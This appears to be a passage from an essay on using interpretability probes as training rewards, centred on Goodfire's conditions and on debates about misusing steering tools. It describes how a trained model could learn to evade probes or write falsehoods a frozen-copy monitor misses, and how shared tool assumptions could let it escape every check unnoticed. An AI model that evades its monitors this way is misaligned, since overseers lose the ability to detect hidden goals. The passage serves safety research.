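Goodfire sets conditions on how developers should do this:

- They should not fight the training process. If the data reward talking like a pirate, simply blocking the pirate direction fails, because the network finds another way to represent the same thing.
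- When they use a probe as a source of reward, they should run it on a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change.
- They should use one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing.
- They should test any such method extensively before using it to train a leading model.

Under the second condition, the frozen copy reads the trained model's answer, and the probe examines the copy's activations. The trained model therefore can't cheat in the easiest way, by rearranging its own activations, and can change the result only by writing a different answer. It might still learn to write falsehoods that the copy fails to recognise.

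Goodfire first tried the method on *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* explains that the company used a hallucination probe both to steer the model while it ran and to reward it during training. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell and that the method held up over billions of tokens of training. It also reports that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model, so training on a probe does not always ruin it.

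Hallucination is a relatively favourable case, however, because people can check many false statements against the facts and would notice if the probe stopped working. They have no such check on a hidden goal. The third condition also gives less protection than it seems, because different tools may share a weakness. Goodfire acknowledges that its most successful tools all make a similar assumption about how networks represent concepts. A model that learned to escape one of them might escape the others, and the developers would lose their independent test without knowing it. Goodfire is more hopeful about testing with flexible tools that turn activations into language, which take too much computation to run throughout training.

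*goodfire and training on interpretability* objects that pressure on any method of reading a model eventually degrades the method. Its author accepts that choosing what a network learns may be different from penalising bad thoughts, but doesn't know whether the difference is large enough. One reader argued that connecting interpretability to the reward could be very helpful for some AI designs, and suggested that compassion in the human brain may work similarly.

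For now, it is probably safest to develop these methods on small models and not use them on the systems people most need to interpret. Goodfire says its techniques can so far shape only fairly simple behaviour. It also warns that the parts of a network change their meaning during training, so the labels need updating.

### Who makes the correction

A tool that corrects a system can also corrupt it. Vetter and colleagues used the same features to repair misaligned models and to make aligned ones misbehave. Wentworth's third step would work for any target, so someone who stole a superintelligence could redirect it as easily as its developers could. The developers could also misuse it. Because "aligned" here means acting as the operators intend, a system that a dictator had redirected towards repression would count as aligned.

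Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, raises a related worry, that people who understand AI systems better will also be able to make them more powerful. He supports interpretability research and guesses that in 2023 it was not yet close to producing insights that would allow this. But he expects that it would produce serious advances in capability before it could make AI safe, and that researchers would then need to stop publishing some of their work. He would like people from different organisations to share findings privately, after committing not to use them to build more powerful systems. One reader added that being able to steer a powerful AI system is itself a powerful capability.

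Another reader thought Soares underestimated the harm secrecy would do. Interpretability depends partly on software, and software improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. This reader would accept AI being six months more advanced in five years if everyone could then look inside their own models fairly easily.

The argument for sharing tools openly is stronger for tools that read a system than for tools that change it, though many do both. A persona vector, for example, can detect flattery or produce it. Keeping such tools secret would stop some people from misusing them, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check what goal those who still had the tools had given their system.
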